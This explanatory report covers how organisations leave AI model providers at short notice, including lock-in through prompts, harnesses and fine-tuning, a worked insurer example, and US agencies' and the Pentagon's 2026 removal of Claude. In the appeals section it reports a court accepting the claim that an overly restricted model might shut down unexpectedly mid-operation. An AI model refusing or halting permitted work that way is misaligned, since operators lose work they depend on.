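# Can organisations stop using an AI model provider at short notice?

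## What leaving a model provider involves

A foundation model provider is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that develops a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. Customers usually send text to a model running on someone else's computers, pay for what they send and receive, and don't hold a copy of the model. Companies and public bodies now use these models to answer staff questions, read documents and write software, and some of that work stops when the model becomes unavailable.

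An exit means ending all use of a provider while the work that depended on it continues by other means. An organisation may plan an exit at its own pace, perhaps to save money. In a stressed exit, a failure, a dispute or a legal order forces the organisation to leave, often at short notice. Short notice can mean anything from minutes to about three months. How hard a stressed exit is depends partly on how the organisation gets its model.

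### Routes to a model

The simplest way to use a model is directly through its developer. A programmer opens an account, receives a key (a secret string that identifies the account) and writes software that sends requests to the developer's API, the interface through which programs call the model.

An organisation can also use a model through a host, the cloud company on whose computers the model runs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through two services. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the service of that name, while AWS handles log-in and billing. AWS operates the other service, Amazon Bedrock, and is the only company that processes the customer's data there. The Claude Platform on AWS has its own capacity, separate from that of Bedrock and of Anthropic's direct API. A customer with accounts on more than one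 can therefore set up failover, which redirects requests automatically when one service stops responding, but must do so in advance. Keys, workspaces and settings do not carry over from a direct account to the AWS platform, and a new account begins on a "Start" tier of usage limits that a customer can raise only through an Anthropic representative. A company that opened its second account during an outage might find these limits too low for its traffic.

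Many organisations use a model through another supplier's software, sometimes without dealing with the developer. Microsoft offers Claude within Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and its other office programs, and treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's terms. One administrator can switch Claude off for a whole organisation, though this may remove some features. Microsoft's July 2026 notice, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, describes a similar switch for models that OpenAI operates. That switch does not affect the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself, so a customer that had to stop using OpenAI would need to check for those separately.

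This kind of indirect dependence is easy to miss. In *Deprecation Notice*, a post on the help forum of the business-software company Zoho, a user shares an email from OpenAI about the closure of its Assistants API in August 2026. The user asks how this affects people who rely on Zoho's integration and what they should do.

### What ties an organisation to its model

An organisation can sometimes point a program at a different model by changing just an address and a key. Moving what it has built or agreed around the old model takes longer. If this makes switching expensive enough to keep a customer that would otherwise leave, economists call it vendor lock-in.

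An organisation's most visible tie to a provider is its prompts, the written instructions that go with each request. In a system that reads insurance claims, a prompt might list the fields to extract and explain what to do with an illegible page. People adjust prompts until a particular model follows them well, and another model may follow them less well. In experiments from 2026, the average loss was fairly small. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on other models, using 400 language-reasoning questions, and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. On programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of 3.5 points from a prompt derived from the model's own reasoning, against 1.3 points from one derived from a different model.

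Results for individual prompts can differ greatly from the averages, however. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved the performance of all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite made five of the seven other models worse, although it had given Flash Lite the largest gain that any model got from its own prompt. An organisation cannot know how its prompts will perform on a new model without a regression test, in which it runs a fixed set of cases on the old and new models to check that the switch has not made the application worse.

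The prompt sits inside a harness, the code that gives a model its instructions, context and tools. The harness matters most for agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each have their own harness, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) mentions reports that some models, including Claude, are trained for a specific one. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in four interchangeable harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness but only 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. On these figures, a team running Claude in OpenHands would lose eight percentage points if it switched only the model to GPT-6 Astra, but gain three if it also switched the harness to PI.

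Differences that large may be unusual. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control missing from earlier comparisons by also running the same model in the same harness twice. On 45 difficult software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. The exceptions included the harness OpenCode, which trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Liu and Han also calculate that a test of 45 tasks detects a gap of a dozen points only about half the time, so an eight-point loss on 63 tasks could easily be chance. Claude's 27-point fall is much harder to attribute to chance, and Li and colleagues identify one mechanism that hurt runs in PI. Its shell sets no default time limit, so when a command hung, the model kept waiting with no error to act on.

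Fine-tuning ties a customer more tightly than either. The customer trains a model further on its own examples, and the result works only with that model. LoRA, a popular method, stores the changes in a small add-on called an adapter. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) explains that an adapter fits only the exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it was trained on. A customer that rents a model often cannot take the tuned version away. For example, a reply in *Download a fine tuned model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, says that Google's Gemini models run only on Google's infrastructure.

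OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers have until 6 January 2027 to start training jobs, and tuned models will run until OpenAI deprecates their base model. Customers who leave can take their training examples with them, if they have kept them, but not the tuned models. Microsoft, which hosts fine-tuning of some OpenAI models on its own schedule, invites customers to bring their training examples.

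Stored data can make leaving just as difficult. The Claude Platform on AWS stores prompts, outputs, uploaded files and "Skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. An organisation with no other copy of this data has to export it while its account still works.

Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud company over several years, and Claude purchases through AWS count towards such a commitment. If a customer switches to a developer whose models AWS does not sell, it has to pay the new supplier and still owes AWS the committed amount.

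Security approvals depend on the cloud service that supplies a model as well as on the model itself. US agencies need cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the federal security authorisation programme, and the Defense Department adds its own levels, such as IL4 and IL5. Anthropic sends customers who need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 to Bedrock. Microsoft kept Claude out of its government clouds in early 2026 because the FedRAMP certification was not yet in place. An agency could therefore be allowed to use Claude through one supplier but unable to use it through another.

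Finally, changing models can disrupt what staff have got used to. The German insurer Allianz reports in *AI at Work* that its internal experimentation platform has produced more than 30,000 AI agents. Such an agent may contain one employee's instructions for a recurring task, and often only that employee would notice if a new model began doing it badly.

### Four ways to lose a model

How much these ties matter depends on what has gone wrong. Four events differ in how much warning the customer gets and what it can still use.

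| Event | Usual notice | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Everything, once service returns |
| Model withdrawal | Weeks or months | The provider's other models, under the same contract |
| Loss of the provider | From none to the period in the contract | Other providers' models |
| Order to the customer to stop | Whatever the order allows | The service still works, but the customer may not use it |

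In an outage the customer can wait, or fail over to another route to the same model. Its prompts and approvals remain good.

Model withdrawals are routine, and each removes one model while leaving the rest of the provider's range available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. After that date, requests to the model return an error. The notice period also depends on where a customer gets the model, because Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud set their own retirement dates. Other hosts also differ, with Databricks announcing retirements 30 or 90 days ahead and DigitalOcean 14 days ahead.

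Some withdrawals come with no useful warning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service abruptly in 2026 and later returned. Ben Lipczynski, of the software-support company Origina, used the episode in TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* to distinguish resilience from security, which means keeping attackers out of a system. Resilience is the ability to carry on when the system is unavailable for any reason, including a government decision that has nothing to do with the customer.

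Losing a whole provider is more serious than losing one model because the customer must deal with a different company. The customer has to retest its prompts in both cases, but changing provider may also require a new contract, a new security review and somewhere else to keep its files.

An organisation may be ordered to stop using a model that still works, as US agencies were when they had to remove Claude in 2026. A second route to the same model is useful in an outage but doesn't help with such an order, because an order that names the developer is likely to cover its models on a cloud host and inside office software too. The customer's first job is to find every place where it uses those models.

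### Planning terms and three measures

Organisations planned for the loss of computer systems long before they rented AI models, and the vocabulary carries over well. NIST, the US standards institute, explains it in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*. Planning begins with a business impact analysis, in which the organisation lists the processes a system supports, works out what happens to each if the system goes down, identifies the resources needed to recover, and decides what to restore first.

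The analysis produces two limits. Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest total disruption that the people responsible for a process, such as paying invoices, will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest that one component, such as a server or a model, can be unavailable before the effect on the process becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because people need time to deal with the work that piles up during the outage. It also affects how much preparation costs, since a system that must return at once needs a duplicate standing ready, while one that can stay down for days may need only a stored backup.

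A fallback is whatever does the work in the meantime, such as another model, older software or people. An exit test is a rehearsal in which the organisation moves a process, or a copy of it, off the provider and measures how long that takes. EU and UK rules require financial firms to keep exit plans for important services, and Microsoft's *Managing concentration risk and exit requirements* is a guide for such firms. Concentration risk is the danger that a supplier's failure will harm a firm, or many firms at once, because they depend on it heavily. Microsoft has an interest in keeping its customers, and it writes that complete disengagement from a major provider may be "unlikely in practice". But it also concedes that its own failover options do not amount to a full exit, and it recommends plans that firms have tested.

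Exits from a model provider can be compared on three measures. The first is the time between losing access and resuming the process, whether a person or a machine does the work. The second is the quality of the results compared with those from before the exit, ideally checked with a regression test. The third is the time until the people responsible for security, data protection and accuracy approve the replacement. Approval may come long before the emergency, if the organisation cleared a second model in advance, or weeks after staff have begun using a substitute.

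Organisations need to measure quality separately because a replacement model can look fine and still behave differently. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested how often an agent kept to its rules under pressure when its stored state stayed the same but the underlying model changed. The rate was 97.1% with Gemma and 93.8% with GLM, so moving from Gemma to GLM would more than double the failures, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

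### An insurer loses its provider

Insurance is a convenient example because its uses of AI are varied and well documented. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). It found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that they relied heavily on outside suppliers. Allianz has announced a partnership with Anthropic that puts Claude into its internal AI platform, gives Claude Code to thousands of its developers, and includes work on agents that process motor and health claims.

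Imagine a smaller insurer with the same three uses, which loses its only provider overnight. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

| Use | Tolerable downtime | Fallback on day one | Replacement in use | Replacement approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chatbot | 3 months | Staff search and write unaided | Same day | 1 week |
| Coding agents | 2 months | Developers write the code themselves | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
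| Claims reader | 4 weeks | Handlers read documents by hand | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |

The chatbot is part of office software whose supplier also offers another developer's models. An administrator switches models by changing a setting, and the existing contract covers the new model. Staff are not allowed to enter customers' details for the first week, while the data-protection officer checks the terms. Some of the small agents that employees have built will give poor answers for more than a week, but the employees can see and correct these answers.

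The insurer's developers could install a different coding agent in an afternoon, but it would send source code to a company the security team has never reviewed, and a review takes three weeks. People worry less about the new agent's quality because automated tests and colleagues' reviews already check every change to the code.

The claims reader takes longer to switch because its mistakes lead to wrong payments that nobody routinely catches later. Engineers need two weeks to repair the prompts and run a regression test on old claims with the personal details removed. In the test, the new model misreads two fields in a hundred, compared with one for the old model. Medical records cannot go to the new supplier until it passes a four-week security and data-protection review. A handler then checks every result for four weeks before managers approve the system.

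That is too slow, and the backlog shows by how much. Suppose 2,000 documents arrive each working day. Handlers can read 1,500 by hand, and once the new system is running, people and machine together can read 2,500. Write *a* for the arrivals, *h* for the number read by hand during the gap, *c* for the capacity afterwards and *T* for the length of the gap in working days. The backlog reaches (*a* − *h*) × *T* documents and then shrinks by *c* − *a* a day, so the whole disruption lasts

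*T* × (1 + (*a* − *h*) / (*c* − *a*)) working days.

With these numbers, claims stay late for twice as long as the gap lasts. Managers will tolerate 20 working days of late claims, so the recovery time objective is 10 working days. The insurer's gap lasts 30 working days, so claims stay late for 60.

If the insurer had already reviewed a second supplier, it would not have needed the four weeks of review. It would have started using the new system after 10 working days, cleared the backlog after 20, and received approval in week six. If the provider had withdrawn only that model, with 60 days' notice, the insurer would have moved to another of the provider's models, with no new supplier to review, and finished in 42 days. With 60 days' notice of losing the provider altogether, it could have begun supervised use of a replacement before the old model was withdrawn, but approval would have come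 on day 70, ten days after the withdrawal.

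## US civilian agencies that replaced Claude within days

US government agencies faced the hypothetical insurer's problem in February 2026, when the president ordered them to stop using Claude even though it still worked.

The order to stop using Claude grew out of a contract dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In autumn 2025 the department was negotiating to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Anthropic's chief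 executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Donald Trump used the social network Truth Social to announce a government-wide ban on Claude. Hegseth announced measures against Anthropic's military business about an hour later.

### Who had to stop at once

In his post, Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He then allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using the products "at various levels".

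News reports differed on which agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, wrote that most agencies had to stop immediately but the Pentagon had six months. DW wrote that the six months applied to the Defense Department "and other agencies". FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* described a six-month deadline for federal agencies in general.

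The post required agencies to stop using Claude at once unless they fell under an exception that gave them six months. The exception went beyond the Pentagon, because it covered "agencies" in the plural. But the post did not explain what made an agency "like" the Department of War. It might have been military work or heavy use of Claude, so a civilian agency with a chatbot could not be sure that it had six months.

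Most civilian agencies acted quickly. The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, a free platform where agencies can test models from several developers. Agencies that had only been trying Claude there lost access immediately. GSA also removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main catalogue of pre-negotiated prices, through which agencies would usually have bought Claude.

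### StateChat changes model

The State Department's switch is the best documented. Thousands of its staff summarise, draft and translate with StateChat, an internal chatbot that relies on software from the data company Palantir. StateChat ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the order. An internal message quoted in the District Court's ruling told officials "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

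Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports, citing an internal document, that the State Department moved the chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The exact day is not public, but the article appeared in the week of 9 March, so the move took at most two weeks. The department also asked employees who had set up custom assistants on Claude to switch to another government-approved model by 6 March, a week after the order.

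State could switch quickly because it had already built StateChat to work with multiple models. A person with direct knowledge of the tool told FedScoop that the order validated that decision. Staff kept the same chatbot, now running on a different model. State seems to have avoided a delay like the four weeks that the insurer in the earlier example lost to a security review of its new supplier.

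The new model's training data was older, however. StateChat's data now ended in May 2024, according to the internal document, while an anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW that Claude's ended in June 2025, about 13 months later. Without newer documents or a search tool, the new StateChat could not have answered questions about events after May 2024, such as who won the US presidential election that November.

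How much this mattered would have depended on the task. An employee who asked for a summary or translation of a pasted cable might have noticed no difference, but one who asked for background on a foreign government might have received a plausible answer that was a year out of date. The State Department has not publicly explained why it chose GPT-4.1 when OpenAI had newer models. A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was already approved and connected to the chatbot.

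### Other agencies

The Treasury's most common use of Anthropic's products was Claude Code. A spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 engineers had been using them for coding and that moving to alternatives had "proceeded easily". Within days the engineers were using OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and testing xAI's Grok. By the end of the first week of March, Anthropic's models were no longer available on the department's systems.

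The spokesman's account is believable, since coding agents are fairly easy to swap. But he was speaking for a department whose secretary, Scott Bessent, had just announced the ban and endorsed it. Only days had passed, too few to know whether the engineers were working more slowly or letting more errors through.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, had less to replace. It used Claude for "summarization, drafting, and decision support", which its 2025 inventory of AI uses listed as a sandbox, or trial. OPM blocked access shortly after the president's post. A spokeswoman said OPM was still in the early stages of introducing the tool and that the agency's functions should not suffer.

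NASA had listed two chatbots, both based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. One was a pilot at the Goddard Space Flight Center that helped employees edit documents and understand code. The other, planned for the Langley Research Center, was to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. FedScoop could not establish whether either chatbot had a backup model. NASA took the more generous reading of the order and said it would "meet the six-month phase out requirement". However, the District Court found that NASA had cut off at least some access around the end of February.

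The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave staff access to an enterprise version of Claude. It had joined OneGov, a GSA programme under which Anthropic and other developers offered agencies their tools for $1, so an agency that left wasted almost no money. HHS switched off enterprise Claude across the department, but told staff by email on Monday 2 March that the shutdown was temporary and that it was waiting for more detailed federal guidance. The email asked the information chiefs of HHS divisions to focus on working out what depended on Claude and finding possible alternatives, "not on implementing changes now".

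HHS therefore reversed the planning order that NIST recommends. It suspended use of the tool rather than exiting, and managers began to list the work that depended on it only after staff had lost access.

HHS also relied on Claude indirectly, through an Anthropic partner that had been using it for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, an HHS agency. According to the District Court, the partner switched to a competing model.

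A quick ban on Claude can miss suppliers' products that use it. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep its users from reaching Anthropic's tools, but these might not stop a supplier's product from calling Claude on another company's servers. The Department of Veterans Affairs' Cybersecurity Operations Center used such a product, software from Andesite AI that ran Claude through Amazon Bedrock to help review possible security incidents. The department suspended its access to Claude for Government, Anthropic's product for public agencies, on 3 March. It did not answer FedScoop's questions about phasing out Claude, so it is unclear whether the Andesite software switched to another model.

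The government also had no complete list of where agencies used Claude. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true number was almost certainly higher, because the inventories leave out national security uses and most research, and some entries do not name the model. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, even though 100 engineers there used it.

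### The injunction and the return to Claude

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the District Court temporarily blocked the ban. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that the government had probably retaliated illegally against the company for criticising it in public. The law firm Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists 17 agencies that the injunction covered, including all those discussed above.

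The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred these agencies from enforcing the president's directive or any instruction based on it. Lin delayed the order's effect by seven days so the government could seek relief from a higher court. The injunction restored the position of 27 February, so agencies could use Claude again but did not have to. An agency could keep its new model if it preferred it for ordinary reasons, such as price or performance.

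On 3 April, five weeks after removing Anthropic, GSA withdrew its announcement. It returned the company's products to the Multiple Award Schedule and said it would offer Claude models in its own chatbot, GSA Chat, and in services for other agencies.

It is less clear how far the other agencies went. According to *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026), the government told the court in a compliance report on 6 April that agencies had rescinded their restrictions, restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate them. This is evidence that staff were allowed to use Claude again, but an agency could restore access without moving any work back.

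On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that a permanent injunction was appropriate. She distinguished agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Claude from those for which the record did not show a final decision. The table compares her findings with the public evidence that each agency resumed using Claude.

| Agency | Finding in August | Evidence of a return |
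|---|---|---|
| GSA | Final order, unlawful | Announced on 3 April that it was restoring Claude |
| State | Final order, unlawful | Only the government's general report to the court |
| Treasury | Final order, unlawful | Only the government's general report to the court |
| OPM | Final order, unlawful | Only the government's general report to the court |
| HHS | No final decision shown | Later gave Anthropic a contract without competition |
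| NASA | No final decision shown | News reports in April that it was deploying Mythos |

FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports the HHS contract and describes Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. The reports about NASA, which the District Court cited, concerned Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, so they do not show that the Goddard or Langley chatbots went back to Claude. There is also no public sign that StateChat went back to Claude.

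Total civilian use has grown well above its level before the ban. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that usage across federal civilian agencies had risen about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February. These are the company's own figures, and they do not distinguish returning agencies from new ones. Still, such growth would be hard to explain if most civilian agencies had stayed away.

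The $1 offer ended in October. Under a new agreement, agencies get a 40% discount and pay for what they use, with no minimum. An agency that had to stop using Claude again would owe Anthropic only for what it had already used.

The legal position is not fully settled. The government appealed against the March injunction, and in August that appeal was on hold while a court in Washington considered a related case. The Justice Department did not immediately respond when FedScoop asked whether it would also appeal against the August ruling (*Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026).

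### The missing quality comparison

The dates show that an agency can change the model behind a chat tool in a week or two if it already has another approved model. They are much weaker evidence of how well the replacement worked. No agency appears to have published a regression test comparing Claude with its successor. For StateChat, the only public measure is the age of the training data, which can't be used to tell whether GPT-4.1 translated worse or made more mistakes in summaries. There are also no public figures for how many custom assistants staff moved by 6 March, how many they abandoned, or how long the work took.

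These tools were also fairly easy to replace, because a person normally reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it and several were still being tested. Trade associations for contractors that had built Claude into products for the government described more trouble, telling the court of "workflows thrown into disarray" and of members having to re-engineer their products. The associations were supporting Anthropic's case and had reason to stress the damage, but their members faced a harder task than changing the model in a chat window.

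The court also issued the injunction less than a month into the six-month phase-out. No civilian agency had to show that it had found and replaced every use of Claude, including those inside other suppliers' software.

The State Department could have measured the loss of quality with little effort. Once the injunction allowed it to use both models, it could have run a few hundred old requests through each and asked staff to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. If it did this, it has not published the results.

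## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from classified systems

The State Department needed at most two weeks to change the model behind its chatbot. The Defense Department took about seven months to remove Claude, even though its own leaders had set the deadline. Its task was harder because it had no approved second model already running on its classified systems, the networks that carry secret intelligence and military plans. In March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on those systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

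The department had the advantage that Claude kept working. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on 27 February, he said the company would keep supplying its services for up to six months. Commanders could therefore use Claude until they had a replacement. Their experience is good evidence of how fast a large organisation can replace a model under orders, but provides little evidence of how it would cope if the model suddenly became unavailable.

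### The designation, the deadline and the appeal

Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when an adversary might use its products for sabotage or spying. The government had reportedly never applied it to an American company.

News reports date the designation to 3, 4 or 5 March because it happened in steps. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a notice the next day, and the Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

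The Pentagon pushed back its deadline for removing Claude. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days in a memo dated 6 March. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days.

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | 6 months | 27 August |
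| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The two memos are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies has not explained the change, but 2 April was also the day the California injunction was due to take effect. The injunction blocked the designation but left the department free to move to other providers. Davies probably reissued the order so that it no longer relied on the label.

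Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the California case concerned only one of them. Anthropic challenged his use of the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI while the United States was fighting Iran.

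On 25 September the same court ruled two to one against Anthropic. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

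The ruling came four days before the final deadline, too late to have much effect on the removal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, had told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean journalist's summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay past the end of August to Claude's presence in several systems.

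Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won, the department could keep its new models, and going back to Claude would mean a second migration.

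### Why the replacement took months

On the classified networks, Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and picked out patterns in them. It did some of this work in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that armed forces use to analyse intelligence and find targets for weapons. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, describes Claude as a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

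Changing the model itself was quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models", and puts the time at minutes. Adapting the software around the model, approving its replacement and changing users' habits were slower.

In a March Reuters article carried by Air Force Times, two people familiar with Maven said it contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. One said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Claude was therefore both the model that read the reports in Maven and a tool that had helped write the program. Finished code keeps running when its author loses access to Claude Code, but someone had to test the prompts on the new model, and the developers had to maintain the workflows with different tools.

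Approval was probably the bigger obstacle. According to the District Court, even a new version of Claude had to be tested on the department's systems before staff could use it in operations. The cloud companies and the department ran security tests, gave the new model prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. A model from a different developer would very likely have faced at least as much scrutiny.

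The department also had to get other models onto its classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply the classified networks. But on 8 June, more than three months later, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for those networks.

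Approval was slow even for unclassified work. OpenAI planned to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for such work, in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) calls months of security testing. Kahn told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

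Some developers had also built agents that searched large amounts of data, and they expected to lose these agents when they changed model. Other users had learned by trial and error where Claude tended to go wrong. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), worried that these users would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the risk to rise slightly in the first weeks after a switch. The usual test of a new model's answers would miss this problem, because it depends on how people check those answers.

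### Excel, and staff who waited

The removal was slowing staff down within weeks. An official told Reuters in March that people were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand with tools including Microsoft Excel. Developers complained about losing Claude Code, although another senior official thought they should not have relied on a single tool. An IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

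These complaints come from anonymous officials who disliked the order, and nobody has published figures for the hours lost. They are still believable, because the officials describe specific tasks and the department had not yet approved a substitute on its classified networks. Staff could continue some of the work in Excel, but more slowly and only when someone had time to do it.

The military meanwhile kept Claude for more urgent work. Reuters' sources said Claude was still supporting operations against Iran after the blacklisting. Davies's first memo allowed exemptions past the deadline for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Only she could grant one, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes her as reserving exemptions for "rare and extraordinary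 circumstances". It isn't publicly known whether she granted any.

Some staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. This made the eventual move larger, since each new workflow would have to be rebuilt. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle within six months. Others thought the change wasteful but complied because they feared for their careers.

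It was reasonable for an individual to wait, because if the two sides settled, the people who had moved quickly would have done the work for nothing. There were also signs of a settlement, which gave staff reason to doubt that the ban was final. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made his determination, Michael emailed Anthropic's Dario Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that the District Court cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos.

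The same delay used up time that the department as a whole needed for testing. Contractors faced a similar choice between committing to another provider and removing Claude so that they could restore it quickly. Keeping the old prompts and settings would make a return easier, but contractors would have to maintain them even though they might never use them again.

### Contractors had to find Claude themselves

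Hegseth's first announcement barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on civilian work. This would have forced some companies to choose between the military and Anthropic. The District Court later noted that the law he was using did not give him that power.

Some contractors acted before anyone had clarified the rule. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, as saying that ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single one. Lockheed relies on Pentagon contracts and made this forecast within a week of the ban, but the forecast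 is consistent with the State Department's experience that switching is easier when several models are available. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence.

The government later narrowed the ban in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California judge that contractors could use Claude for civilian customers and other federal agencies. It said the designation did not even stop them from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon could still forbid that by other means.

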